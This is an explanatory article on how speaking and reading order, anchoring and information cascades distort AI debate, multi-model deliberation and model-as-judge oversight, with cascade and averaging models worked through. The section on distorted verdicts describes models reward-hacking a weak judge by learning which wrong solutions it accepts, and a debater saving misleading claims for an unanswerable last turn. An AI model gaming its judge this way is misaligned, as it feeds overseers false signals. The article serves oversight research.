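# Order effects and anchoring when AI models debate, deliberate and judge one another

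## Where speaking order enters oversight by several models

An order effect is any change in a group's or judge's decision that comes only from the order in which the group's members speak or the judge reads what they wrote. Psychologists and legal scholars have long studied order effects in juries, committees and expert panels. These effects now matter for artificial intelligence too, because many proposals for supervising language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, have several models argue, confer or grade one another, and someone has to choose the order.

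Researchers propose having models check other models because human judgment is in short supply. Developers train a model partly by having people compare two replies, then pushing the model towards the kind they preferred. These comparisons are expensive and slow, and sometimes people cannot make them at all. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) notes that an AI agent may act faster than a person can review its work, or may work outside the reviewer's expertise. Researchers use the term "scalable oversight" for methods meant to keep supervision accurate when a system is better at the task than its supervisor.

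Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal note in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) that developers already rely heavily on expert labels, ratings from other models, or both in fields such as creative writing, where no program can check an answer. More elaborate oversight methods remain experimental, and *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a leading laboratory using scalable oversight protocols in production.

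### Three arrangements

In judged debate, two models argue for opposing answers and a human or model judge decides between them. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed it as a zero-sum training game in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Two agents see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a limit, and a human judge decides which agent gave the most true and useful information. The hope is that the agents learn to give answers they could defend, so that after training the debate can stop at the opening answers.

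"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of a question about where to go on vacation. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge only has to settle this last point, not compare everything about the two destinations. The method depends on the claim, which the three researchers call empirical, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." They also draw an analogy from complexity theory, in which a judge limited to quick computations can settle any question in the class PSPACE (problems solvable with a modest amount of memory, however long they take) if both debaters play perfectly. A judge who only checks a single proposed answer can settle questions in NP, which most computer scientists believe to be a much smaller class. In a first small test, two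 programs argued over a handwritten digit by revealing six of its pixels, and a weak classifier's accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9%.

Irving and colleagues noted that taking turns puts the two debaters in unequal positions, which might help or hurt whoever goes first. They listed three remedies. The debaters can write simultaneously. They can hold two debates with the order swapped, which doubles the judge's reading. Or the judge can give the disadvantaged debater extra points, like the 6.5 points, called komi, that the second player gets in Go.

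In deliberation, several models exchange answers and reasons, revise, and then vote or converge, without a separate judge. *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (2023) presented an early version. The technical literature still calls the method multi-agent debate, so it is easily confused with debate before a judge. In *ChatEval*, Chan, Chen and colleagues (2023) built a panel of models that discusses the quality of a text, and they tried several formats. In one, the models speak one by one in a set order. In another, all the models write each round at the same time, which Chan and colleagues intended to cancel the effect of speaking order. A variant of the simultaneous format adds a model that summarises each round for the rest. The panel's result is a majority vote or an average score.

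In the simplest arrangement, one model grades others: it reads a question and one or more answers from other models, then returns a score or a preference. Training that uses these judgments as rewards is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback. The models don't take turns, but when the grader compares two answers, one still has to come first in the prompt.

### One question, three protocols

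A language model writes its reply a small piece at a time, and each piece depends on all the text before it, including the instructions, the question and anything else the surrounding program has added. When Chan and colleagues had the models on their panel speak one by one, the program added the earlier speakers' words to the next model's prompt. Every later model therefore receives an early answer as part of its input, just as it receives the question, so a mistake in the first reply can directly affect the third.

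For example, three models, A, B and C, might be asked for the average speed of a car that drives to a town at 60 km/h and returns by the same road at 40 km/h. The answer is 48 km/h, because the car spends more time at the slower speed, but many people give the tempting answer, 50. Answering alone, A could get 48 while B and C say 50, though either of them might switch to 48 after reading A's calculation.

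With secret answers the vote is 2–1 for 50. The group is wrong, but it is wrong in every order, because no model reads another. (If a judge read the three answers instead of counting them, the order on the page could matter.)

Simultaneous rounds begin with the same three answers. The program then shows each model what the others wrote and asks again. C's prompt now contains A's answer and B's answer, one after the other. If C gives more weight to the answer it reads last, it moves to 48 when A's is last and stays at 50 when B's is, and C's vote decides the outcome. Reading order can therefore still matter when models write simultaneously, even though there is no speaking order. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) found in *Key Decision-Makers in Multi-Agent Debates* that answers further down the list carried more weight in rounds of this kind.

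Speaking order can affect the result in more ways when models take fixed turns. If the order is A, B, C, both weaker models read A's calculation before they have written anything, and the group may well vote 3–0 for 48. If the order is B, C, A, then B writes 50 and C, which was already inclined towards 50, agrees. Even if A holds out against them, the group votes 2–1 for 50. Further rounds could still correct the answer, but B and C would have to retract answers they had already given.

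The protocols differ in how many independent answers they collect. In *When Order Matters*, Xu, Hooi and Qiao (2026) had three models reply in a fixed order for four rounds, and only the first of the twelve replies was independent of the other models. If the same models had answered simultaneously in each round, the first round would have produced three independent answers.

### Five mechanisms

At least five different things could sway the outcome in the car example. People often call all of them order bias, but a fix for one may not help with another.

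Anchoring occurs when an early answer or number influences later judgments more than the information it carries justifies. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman gave the classic demonstration in *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974). They spun a wheel of fortune in front of participants, asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number on the wheel, and then asked for the percentage itself. The median estimate was 25% among people who saw a 10 and 45% among those who saw a 65. Paying participants for accuracy did not reduce the effect. An anchor can also come from a person's own partial calculation. High school students given five seconds to estimate 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 had a median guess of 2,250, while another group shown the same product in ascending order had a median guess of 512. The correct answer is 40,320. Tversky and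 Kahneman proposed that people start from the first value they have and adjust it too little.

The wheel experiment can be adapted to test models. An experimenter can put an answer in the early slot, state in the prompt that a random process chose it, and check whether later answers still drift towards it. A randomly chosen answer carries no evidence, so evidence cannot explain the drift. In a judged debate, the anchor is more often a framing than a number. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of legal cases in which an early hypothesis still dominates after the evidence should have shifted the assessment. Their experiment used detective stories. They gave the anchoring rhetoric sometimes to the side accusing the true culprit and sometimes to the side accusing an innocent suspect, so that a shift towards the rhetoric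 could not be mistaken for a shift towards the truth.

A model may also stick to its own first answer. In a transcript this can look just like anchoring, but hiding the other models' answers will not prevent it. A tester can separate the two by showing the model its earlier answer under another model's name, or deleting that answer from the prompt, and asking again. If the model keeps the answer only when it appears under its own name, the cause is that the answer is labeled as its own. The habit seems to be strong: *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (2026) reports that models finished a debate on the option they had started with in 92.2% to 96.6% of cases. This probably makes speaking order matter more, because a model that rarely takes back an answer can be persuaded mainly before it gives one, and of the three protocols only fixed turns let it see other models' answers by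 then.

Position bias is a judge's tendency to prefer an answer because of its place in the text, regardless of its content. The test for it swaps the answers' positions without changing their wording, so a changed verdict must come from how the judge reads them. If the judge favors whichever answer comes second, that is evidence against anchoring on the first. If it favors whichever comes first, the cause could be either position bias or anchoring, and the random-answer test is needed to distinguish them. According to *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), position bias is most pronounced when the answers are close in quality, which is also when careful judging is most needed.

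Last-word advantage is the gain a side gets from replying to an opponent who cannot reply again. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) illustrate it in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* with two debaters, Alice and Bob. When they take turns, Bob can rebut Alice's final argument, but Alice cannot rebut Bob's. Bob's speech also comes last on the page, so his win count mixes the last-word advantage with recency, the greater weight a reader may give to whatever came last. To separate the two effects, Kenton and colleagues kept Bob's speech last and varied only whether he had seen Alice's speech when writing it. They found no significant difference. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, still avoided sequential turns, citing earlier evidence that they can tilt a judge towards the second speaker.

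An information cascade is a run of decisions in which each person or model rationally follows earlier choices and ignores its own evidence. In the order B, C, A, if A has grounds for treating B and C as no less reliable than itself, two votes for 50 outweigh its one private calculation, and giving way is reasonable. But C's vote may add little evidence, because C may have mostly followed B. An experimenter can test for a cascade by changing how much evidence the earlier answers provide without changing their wording, for example by telling A that C copied B, or that both answers come from a model that usually fails such questions. A rational follower then gives the answers less weight, while a model affected by anchoring or conformity keeps moving towards them. Conformity here means changing an answer because others hold a different one, not because they gave a better reason. The experimenter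 also needs each model's independent first answer to know whether it had any private evidence to ignore.

Simply reversing the speaking order measures several of these at once. Xu and colleagues describe their comparison as a total effect, which includes any changes in what later speakers wrote because the earlier turns were different.

### Four measures

Accuracy is the share of questions on which the final decision is correct. It says nothing about who brought the decision about.

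To measure influence, Xu and colleagues divide a team into a strong side and a weak side and compare what each answers alone, *a*<sub>S</sub> and *a*<sub>W</sub>, with the group's final answer, *a*<sub>F</sub>. They count only questions on which the two sides disagree at the start and the group ends on one of those two answers. The strong side's influence is the percentage of these questions on which *a*<sub>F</sub> = *a*<sub>S</sub>, and the weak side's is the remaining percentage. Answers given alone are the right baseline because an answer given during the discussion may already reflect what earlier speakers said.

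Win rate by speaking position is the share of judged debates that the first or the second speaker wins. It can reveal a bias toward one position that accuracy misses. Suppose a judge would pick the truthful side 70% of the time if order did not matter, but speaking second adds ten percentage points to either side's chance of winning. The truthful side then wins 80% of its debates when it speaks second and 60% when it speaks first. If it speaks in each position equally often, accuracy is still 70%, but the second speaker wins 60% of all debates. This balance is essential because if the truthful side always speaks second, a high win rate for second speakers may only mean that truth tends to win.

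A position swap tests the consistency of a judge that compares two texts by presenting each pair in both orders. According to *LLMAdBench* (2026), a stable judge should switch its choice between the labels A and B after the swap and leave ties unchanged; eight model judges broke this rule in 31.4% of cases on average. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) instead measures how far the win rate of the answer shown first, taken over both orders, is from one half. The two measures can give very different results. Suppose a judge sees 100 pairs and picks the same answer both times in 60 of them. In 20 pairs it picks whichever answer is shown first, and in the other 20 whichever is shown second. The answer shown first wins exactly half the time, so this judge shows no bias on the second measure, yet 40% of its verdicts depend on the order. Even perfect consistency doesn't imply accuracy, since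 a judge that always prefers the longer answer would also be consistent under every swap.

Influence and accuracy can come apart just as far. Xu and colleagues teamed one strong model with two copies of a weaker one and moved the strong model from the last seat to the first:

| Strong model speaks | Strong side's influence | Group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Last | 58.8% | 66.4% |
| First | 79.8% | 68.8% |

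About 45% of questions counted towards influence, so out of 1,000 questions, roughly 450 were disagreements. The strong model's answer prevailed in about 265 of these when it spoke last and 359 when it spoke first. The group therefore switched to the strong model's answer on about 94 questions, but got only about 23 more right, because a switch gains a point when the strong model is right, loses one when the weaker model was right, and makes no difference to the score when both were wrong. For instance, 45 gains, 22 losses and 27 swaps of one wrong answer for another would give these totals.

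As a rule of thumb, accuracy should change by roughly the change in influence times the gap in accuracy between the two sides when each answers alone. This assumes that the disagreements decided by speaking order are a random sample of all disagreements. The strong models scored 62.3% alone and the weak ones 41.3%, a gap of 0.21. Multiplying that by the 0.21 change in influence gives an expected gain of 4.4 percentage points. The measured gain was about half that, perhaps because speaking order mostly decided questions on which the strong model had a smaller advantage than usual. If the two sides are equally accurate alone, the expected change in accuracy is zero, however much influence shifts.

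### What a distorted verdict costs

During training, a judge gives many thousands of verdicts, and the model adapts to whatever the judge favours. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) rewarded a model for mathematical solutions that a weaker judge model accepted. With no opponent to point out errors, the reward kept rising while the share of correct answers fell, because the model had learned which wrong solutions the judge would accept. Researchers call this exploitation of a judge's weaknesses judge hacking. Elasky and colleagues point out that accepting a wrong answer is worse than rejecting a right one, because it teaches the model that flawed reasoning is acceptable, whereas a wrongful rejection only withholds a reward.

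An advantage from speaking order is more dangerous when a debater can enlarge it by its choice of words. A model in training could then learn, for example, to save a misleading claim for a final turn that nobody gets to answer. A fixed bonus for the second speaker, whatever that speaker wrote, would give the model no such tactic to learn. It would only make the verdicts less informative, since few of them can depend on the arguments if the second speaker wins nine debates in ten.

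Developers can at least randomise the speaking order over thousands of training debates, so that its effects average out. They can't do this for a single safety decision. Suppose a panel of models reviews a change that an AI agent has made to a company's software, and votes on whether it goes live. The panel meets once, in one order. If the first reviewer writes that the change is harmless and the others defer to that judgment, the change goes live.

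## Mathematical models of how early speakers gain weight

When later reviewers defer to the first one, the cause may be an information cascade. In *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992) showed that cascades tend to start after only a few decisions, and that the group then does little better than its first member would have alone.

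### Two votes are enough

Suppose the software change that the panel of models reviews is equally likely to be safe or harmful. Each reviewer privately finds one clue, which points to the truth 70% of the time, independently of the other clues. The reviewers vote in a fixed order, and each sees the earlier votes but not the clues behind them. Each votes for whichever possibility is more probable given its own clue and the earlier votes, and tosses a coin if the two are equally probable.

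The first reviewer votes the way its clue points, so everyone can infer the clue from the vote. Suppose it votes "safe". The second reviewer also votes "safe" if its own clue points to safe. If its clue points to harm, the two clues cancel out and it tosses a coin to decide its vote.

Now suppose both have voted safe and the third reviewer's clue points to harm. Bayes' rule has it work out how probable its observations would be if the change were safe, and how probable if it were harmful:

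| What the third reviewer observes | Probability if safe | Probability if harmful |
|---|---|---|
| First vote is "safe" | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Second vote is "safe" | 0.70 + ½ × 0.30 = 0.85 | 0.30 + ½ × 0.70 = 0.65 |
| Own clue points to harm | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| All three together | 0.1785 | 0.1365 |

The probability that the change is safe is therefore 0.1785 / (0.1785 + 0.1365), or about 57%, so the third reviewer votes safe, against its own clue. It would also have voted safe if its clue had pointed to safe, so its vote gives the fourth reviewer no new information. The fourth reviewer and everyone after it therefore face the same decision as the third, and they all vote safe whatever their clues are.

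The long-run chance of settling on the right answer can be calculated by taking the reviewers in pairs. The first two both vote correctly with probability 0.70 × 0.85 = 0.595, and both vote wrongly with probability 0.30 × 0.65 = 0.195. In the remaining 21% of cases they split. Their clues must then have disagreed, because a second reviewer whose clue matched the first vote would have followed it. The two clues cancel out, which leaves the third reviewer in the same position as the first. This repeats until a pair agrees, so the chance that the cascade is correct is 0.595 / (0.595 + 0.195), or 75.3%. For clues that are right with probability *p*, the formula is *p*(*p* + 1) / [2(1 − *p* + *p*²)]. A cascade usually starts quickly, and the chance that ten reviewers vote without starting one is 0.21⁵, about 1 in 2,400.

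A long line of reviewers is about five percentage points more accurate than a single reviewer, and a quarter of such lines end up unanimously or almost unanimously wrong. The order of the clues can determine whether a line ends up right or wrong. If the first two clues point to safe and the next two to harmful, everyone votes safe, but if the same clues arrive in the reverse order, everyone votes harmful.

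If the second reviewer always followed its own clue when in doubt, instead of tossing a coin, later reviewers would have better information. Two matching votes would then mean two matching clues, and the cascade would be right 0.49 / (0.49 + 0.09), or 84%, of the time.

Cascades are also easy to break, because they rest on little evidence no matter how many reviewers have joined. After two matching votes for safe, the odds in favour of safe are about 3 to 1. A public clue pointing to harm, if it is as reliable as a reviewer's private clue, cuts those odds to about 1.3 to 1, and the next reviewer goes back to voting with its own clue. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch used this to explain why fashions and medical fads can collapse suddenly.

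Abhijit Banerjee independently published a similar model in the same year. In their survey *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021) describe how it differs. People look for one correct point on a line from 0 to 1. Some get no clue, while others get one that is either exactly right or pure noise, and they can't tell which. Only an exact hit earns a reward, so people have no reason to move slightly from a predecessor's choice towards their own clue. They copy the exact point, which may be wrong. Cascades therefore don't require a yes-or-no question, although most versions of the model use one.

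### Eleven secret votes, and eleven copies

If eleven reviewers voted secretly, each on its own clue, the majority would be right whenever at least six of them were. The probability of that is the sum of C(11, *k*) × 0.7<sup>*k*</sup> × 0.3<sup>11−*k*</sup> for *k* from 6 to 11, or 92.2%. Eleven reviewers who vote in turn stay at 75.3%, even if the panel counts all eleven votes at the end, because the majority only repeats the first matching pair's vote. The majority of three secret votes would be right 78.4% of the time, more often than a sequential panel of any length.

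The 92% figure assumes that the reviewers err independently, but copies of one language model don't. They have the same weights, the learned numbers that determine how a model responds, so a question that misleads one copy will tend to mislead the rest. If the copies also read the same prompt, their replies differ only because of randomness in how each one is generated, and that randomness hardly counts as private evidence.

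Suppose that a model is right 90% of the time on six out of ten questions, and 40% of the time on the other four. One copy scores 70% overall, like the reviewers above. On the easier questions, a majority vote of eleven copies is almost always right. On the harder ones it is right only 25% of the time, because voting favours the answer the model gives most often, which on these questions is the wrong one. Overall, the eleven copies score 69.8%, no better than one copy, and a very large panel would do worse, with a score approaching 60%.

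These numbers are only an illustration, and copies whose errors overlapped less would fall between 70% and 92%. Secret voting can't close the gap, because it stops reviewers from copying each other's errors but not from making the same error separately. Reviewers with different training or different documents would help to the extent that they fail on different questions.

People who read a panel's verdict may not notice the problem. *Shared Evidence* reports that lay reasoners were insensitive to whether several reports rested on the same evidence, and did not necessarily prefer more diverse sources. More independence is not always better, however. In *The problem of dependency*, Pilditch, Hahn and Lagnado (2025) describe simple cases in which Bayesian analysis contradicts the usual assumptions about the value of independence, and they warn that intuition is a poor guide to it.

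### Where the assumptions fail

The cascade model assumes that reviewers see only one another's votes. Bikhchandani and colleagues compared this with a version in which everyone also sees the earlier clues. In that version, the eleventh reviewer knows all eleven clues and is right 92% of the time, as often as the majority in a secret vote, and a long enough run of contrary clues can always reverse the group's choice.

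Language models usually publish their reasoning, which brings them closer to this second version, though how close depends on what the reasoning contains. If the third reviewer writes "I found a possible memory leak, but the other two approved, so I approve", the fourth learns about the possible leak. If the third instead writes a fluent argument for approval and omits the leak, the fourth is worse off than if it had seen only the vote, because it may treat the argument as new evidence.

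Stating confidence can prevent a cascade just as stating evidence can. In this version, each reviewer gives the exact probability that the change is safe. If the first reviewer's clue points to safe, it writes 70%. The second then writes 84% if its clue agrees and 50% if it doesn't. The third can work out both clues from these two numbers, so no cascade starts.

Adding "unsure" to a yes-or-no ballot can make a sequential panel worse, while a finer confidence scale can make it better. In their survey, Bikhchandani and colleagues consider people who take turns estimating a value that is either 0 or 1, with a penalty equal to the squared error. If the only options are 0, ½ ("unsure") and 1, someone whose clue is right 70% of the time does best to choose ½. The penalty is then always 0.25, compared with an average of 0.30 for following the clue. The first person therefore chooses ½ whatever the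 clue was, the next person learns nothing and does the same, and so does everyone after them. With only 0 and 1 available, the first answer would at least have revealed a clue. Five options instead of three cut the typical error from 0.5 to less than 0.2.

The model also assumes that all clues are equally good, but often they aren't, and small differences matter. If the first reviewer is right 71% of the time and the rest 70%, the second already does best to follow the first, and the whole panel is right 71% of the time instead of 75%. A much better informed reviewer who votes late can break a cascade. The survey credits Smith and Sørensen with the more general result that if there is no upper limit to how strong a clue can be, the group eventually settles on the right answer, though it may take very long. Software review might be such a case, since a reviewer occasionally finds an input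 that crashes the program every time, and no number of earlier approvals outweighs that.

The mathematical model also assumes that each reviewer speaks once, in a fixed order that all of them know. AI models that deliberate usually speak several times. Repeating the votes adds no information, because a vote that didn't depend on the reviewer's own clue in the first round won't reveal that clue in the second, but further rounds let someone ask for the evidence. Finally, the model assumes that reviewers care only about being right, so it doesn't explain herding by people who copy a predecessor to protect their reputation.

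### Cascades among people in the laboratory

Anderson and Holt (1997), in *Information Cascades in the Laboratory*, tested the model in an experiment. They chose one of two urns without showing participants which. Each participant privately saw one draw from the urn. Participants then took turns announcing which urn they thought it was, and were paid for correct guesses. Cascades formed in most of the rounds in which the early guesses made one possible. Hung and Plott (2001), in *Information Cascades*, replicated the result and added a version with majority rule and another that rewarded participants for matching other people's reports. They also observed substantial cascades in the version that rewarded matching.

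*Do We Follow Others When We Should?* (Weizsäcker, 2010) later pooled 13 such experiments and found that people follow others less readily than the theory predicts. A rational participant should abandon a private signal as soon as it is more likely wrong than right, but the average participant did so only when the odds against the signal were higher than 2 to 1. When following others paid better, participants made the wrong choice more than half the time.

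In a comment on *Do We Follow Others when We Should?*, Ziegelmeyer, March and Krügel (2012) objected that Weizsäcker had estimated the quality of the signals from the data, although the experimenters had told participants the true figures. With the true figures, and 30,683 decisions from a largely overlapping set of experiments, the bias shrank but did not disappear. Participants went against their own signal once the chance that it was wrong reached about 61%, compared with 68% in Weizsäcker's analysis. They followed others in 60% of the cases where they should have, earning 87% of what the best choice would have paid, and followed their own signal in 92% of the cases where that was the better choice.

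The third reviewer in the worked example has a 57% chance of holding a wrong clue, which is below either threshold. A typical participant in that position would therefore vote with the clue, and the cascade would start later, on more evidence. (If the second voter is known to favour its own clue when in doubt, the chance rises to 70%, which is above both thresholds.) This evidence suggests that a bias somewhat protects people from cascades, but language models may not share it to the same degree.

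Experiments also test whether people who see a finished sequence of votes realise how little the later ones may add. In the usual test, four fifths of the balls in an urn are one colour, and several informants each draw a ball and announce which colour they think predominates. If three informants announce "red" without hearing each other, the odds in favour of red are 64 to 1. If they announce it in turn, and each reasons as in the cascade model, the odds are only 6 to 1, because the first announcement multiplies the odds by 4, the second multiplies them by 1.5 and the third leaves them unchanged.

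People mostly don't adjust for dependence between informants. In three experiments, Xie and Hayes (2022), *Sensitivity to Evidential Dependencies in Judgments Under Uncertainty*, found that participants' beliefs moved about as far whether or not the informants had heard each other. When asked which of these two kinds of testimony was more informative, roughly equal shares defended each, and a quarter had no preference. In a similar earlier study by Whalen, Griffiths and Buchsbaum (2018), *Sensitivity to Shared Information in Social Learning*, participants became more sceptical only if one of three informants dissented or if all three had looked at the same ball.

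Richardson, Davis and Keil, in *Agenda setting and The Emperor's New Clothes*, doubt that this shows blindness to cascades. Observers may not expect an informant to trust a stranger's guess over a ball he has just seen. They are roughly right, given how stubborn participants were in the pooled experiments, so failing to discount a sequence of human votes does less harm than the 64-to-6 comparison suggests.

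Richardson and his colleagues gave people a more obvious reason for suspicion. Participants read about a five-person team choosing between two model airplanes. Four members privately preferred the blue one, and the fifth, who preferred the yellow one, spoke first. When the description called the first speaker very popular, 88 of 118 participants expected at least one later speaker to vote yellow, compared with 46 of 120 when it did not mention popularity. In each group, about three quarters expected all four to keep believing in blue. Participants trusted the design they thought the team privately believed in, not the one that won the vote. This suggests that people can discount a sequence of votes when they see why someone would hide an opinion, but are much worse at doing so when the later speakers are honest and rational.

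### Moving halfway to the speaker

Cascades concern choices, but when a group has to agree on a number, its members usually compromise. *Anchoring in Deliberations* (Hartmann and Rafiee Rad, 2018) showed that compromise also favours whoever speaks first. In the simplest version of the model, everyone considers everyone else equally reliable. One person states an estimate, and each listener moves their own estimate halfway towards it. The next person then states their updated estimate, and the listeners again move halfway towards it. The group repeats this process in the same order until everyone agrees.

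Suppose three reviewers estimate the chance that a software change will cause an outage. A thinks 80%, and B and C each think 10%, so their average is 33%. They take turns announcing their current estimates, and each listener moves halfway toward the number announced. If A speaks first, B and C move to 45%. B then announces 45%, and A moves to 62.5%. C also announces 45%, and A moves to 53.75%. In the second round, A's announcement moves B and C to just over 49%, and the group eventually converges on 50%. If A speaks last in each round, the group converges on 20%.

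Hartmann and Rafiee Rad prove that the group always reaches a consensus and that each speaker's initial opinion counts for more than any later speaker's. We can find the exact weights of the first, second and third speaker's initial opinions, *w*<sub>1</sub>, *w*<sub>2</sub> and *w*<sub>3</sub>, by looking at the discussion just after A has spoken for the first time. The rest of the discussion follows the same rules with the order B, C, A, so B's current opinion has weight *w*<sub>1</sub> in the consensus and C's has weight *w*<sub>2</sub>. B's current opinion is the average of A's and B's initial opinions, so B's initial opinion has weight *w*<sub>1</sub>/2. B was the second speaker in the full discussion, so this weight is also *w*<sub>2</sub>, which means *w*<sub>2</sub> = *w*<sub>1</sub>/2. The same reasoning for C gives *w*<sub>3</sub> = *w*<sub>2</sub>/2. The three weights must add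 up to 1, so they are 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7.

Nothing in the argument depends on moving exactly halfway. If listeners move a fraction *a* of the distance, a share 1 − *a* of B's original opinion survives A's speech, and each speaker's weight is 1 − *a* times the previous speaker's:

| Fraction *a* moved | Weights of three speakers | First of eleven speakers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 57%, 29%, 14% | 50% |
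| 0.25 | 43%, 32%, 24% | 26% |
| 0.10 | 37%, 33%, 30% | 15% |

With equal weights, each of eleven speakers would have 9%. Cautious listeners weaken the effect considerably, although they also take more rounds to agree.

The group loses accuracy much as it would in a cascade, because everyone after the first few speakers contributes almost nothing. If the initial estimates err independently and by similar amounts, the consensus of a very large group of halfway listeners has one third of the error variance of a single estimate, the same as a plain average of three people's estimates.

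Hartmann and Rafiee Rad call the effect structural because it comes from the procedure and not from lapses of memory or attention. But the listeners still make an error by treating B's announcement of 45% as an independent opinion. Half of it comes from A, so they count A's opinion twice. A listener who tracked who had heard whom could correct for this, but Xie and Hayes's participants failed to do so.

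Simultaneous updating removes the effect. If all three reviewers write down their estimates and each then adopts the average of the three, everyone arrives at 33% in one step. If they instead give their own opinions extra weight, repeated rounds still converge on the plain average, as long as all of them do so to the same degree and treat the others equally, because no opinion influences the group before the others do. Rafiee Rad, Braun and Roy, in *Anchoring as a Structural Bias of Deliberation*, consider this remedy too idealised for human groups, since people would have to listen to everyone's remarks without being influenced by any of them until the end. This objection is much weaker for language models because the program that runs the discussion can withhold the other answers, though they still appear in some order once it shows them.

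### Unequal speakers

Hartmann and Rafiee Rad ran simulations to test whether the first speaker's advantage persists when members differ in reliability, as they do in real groups. Each simulated member has its own level of reliability and of skill at judging the reliability of others. Members rate one another's reliability as high, medium or low. A highly reliable listener ignores a speaker who seems unreliable, and an unreliable listener adopts the opinion of a speaker who seems highly reliable. When the two are one category apart, the listener gives three quarters of the weight to the opinion of whichever ranks higher. Hartmann and Rafiee Rad measured how often the consensus was closer to the first speaker's initial opinion than to anyone else's.

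In groups of 5 to 41 members, a member with a reliability of 0.85 had far more influence speaking first than in the middle or at the end. Speaking first was an advantage even when the first speaker had a reliability of 0.6 and everyone else 0.9. More accurate judgments of reliability strengthened the effect when the first speaker was better than the rest and weakened it when the first speaker was worse. Both changes are desirable, but the effect persisted in both cases even with finer categories of reliability.

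In the later study, Rafiee Rad and his co-authors compared speaking order with other sources of influence. Their simulated groups had 3 to 99 members, each of whom ranked three options. After each member announced a ranking, the others moved towards it by an amount that depended on a weight the whole group assigned to that speaker. The researchers measured how far the group's final ranking was from each member's initial one, as a percentage of the maximum distance. Speaking first brought the final ranking 21.7 percentage points closer to the speaker's initial one, while having the highest weight in the group brought it only 2.4 points closer. A highest-weight member who spoke first gained about 41 points over one who spoke later.

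The averages across group sizes hide an exception for small panels. In groups of three, the most heavily weighted member was among those closest to the result in 64% of runs, compared with 54% for the first speaker. By groups of seven, the first speaker was more often among the closest. The benefit of speaking early also shrinks quickly with each later position. In groups of 51, the first speaker gained 21.7 points over the last, the second 10.5, the third 4.8 and the fourth 1.5, and after that position made no difference. The benefit comes close to halving with each position, as in the simpler model, though the listeners here follow a different rule.

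The first speaker's advantage depends heavily on how willing listeners are to change their views. When Rafiee Rad and colleagues stopped listeners from giving a speaker more weight than they gave themselves, the first speaker's gain fell from 21.7 points to 4.7. A first speaker whom nobody trusted had no advantage. The number of members who initially shared the first speaker's view made little difference.

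To test whether such results depend on the particular rules modellers choose, Leyva Galano (2024), in *Anchoring in deliberations of structured groups*, studied a large family of possible discussions in which members update one after another. The discussions that favour the first speaker clearly outnumber those that don't, and the imbalance grows with the number of opinions the group considers acceptable. The proof covers cases with many acceptable opinions, and simulations support the result for smaller numbers.

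None of this establishes that actual groups behave the same way. In 2018, Hartmann and Rafiee Rad searched for established empirical evidence of this effect and found only anecdotes. Mayer and Kimmerle, in *Minimizing Social Biases in Group Judgments with Sequential Collaboration*, describe a contrary result from chains of people who, like Wikipedia editors, each see the current estimate and either adjust it or leave it alone. The estimates became more accurate along the chain, and about as accurate as an average of independent judgments. This is likely because people can leave an estimate unchanged. If those who know little do so and those who know more make corrections, the chain gives more weight to people who know more, which neither model's fixed rules allow for.

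### Information withheld and information diluted

The two models lose information at different points. In the averaging model, later speakers' opinions enter the discussion but get too little weight. Someone who has the transcript and knows how far listeners move toward each opinion they hear can work out where each speaker started. B announced 45% after hearing 80%, so B must have started at 10%. C must also have started at 10%, because A's 80% moved C to 45% and B's 45% then left C there. That person can then calculate the plain average of the three starting opinions, 33%, without asking anyone another question.

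Once a cascade starts, the reviewers' votes no longer reveal their clues. The third reviewer votes "safe" whichever way its clue points, so two panels with opposite evidence can produce identical votes, and no reweighting can distinguish them. The clues have to be collected directly, either before the voting or by asking each reviewer afterwards what it found.

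## Models of who should speak first

An organiser who can't collect the clues directly can still choose a speaking order that draws more of them out. The best-known rule is that juniors speak before seniors. It comes from the Mishnah, a code of Jewish law that rabbis compiled around 200 CE, and applies to trials that could end in a death sentence. In Danby's (1919) translation, *Tractate Sanhedrin*, a court usually asked its eldest judge first, but the 23 judges in a capital case began with the lesser judges, who sat at the side. Other rules protected the accused: a majority of one was enough to acquit but not to convict, and a judge who had argued for acquittal could not switch sides. Unlike these rules, the speaking order favours neither verdict and only protects the juniors' opinions.

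In the *Babylonian Talmud*, Rabbi Aha bar Papa derives the rule that junior judges speak before the head of the court from a play on words in Exodus 23:2. He reads the Hebrew for "in a case" as "against the chief", so the verse forbids judges to contradict the head of the court. If the chief spoke first, nobody could disagree. The Jewish Theological Seminary's *Whose Opinion Is It Really?* quotes Maimonides, who gave this reason, and the later commentator Israel Lifschitz, who thought juniors would be too abashed to dissent. A translator's note in Sefaria's *Jerusalem Talmud Sanhedrin.4.7* mentions the influence of an authoritative voice, which suggests that juniors might also change their minds. A secret ballot lets judges dissent without fear, but it records their independent opinions only if they vote before they hear the chief.

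### Experts with a reputation to protect

*Information aggregation in debate* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2001) examines the rule with a model in which experts advise a decision-maker on a yes-or-no question. Each expert speaks once, in front of the others, and has one private clue that may be wrong. Everyone knows how accurate each expert's clues are on average. The experts want people to think they are well informed once the truth comes out, and don't care what the decision-maker does. They know no more than anyone else about how good they are.

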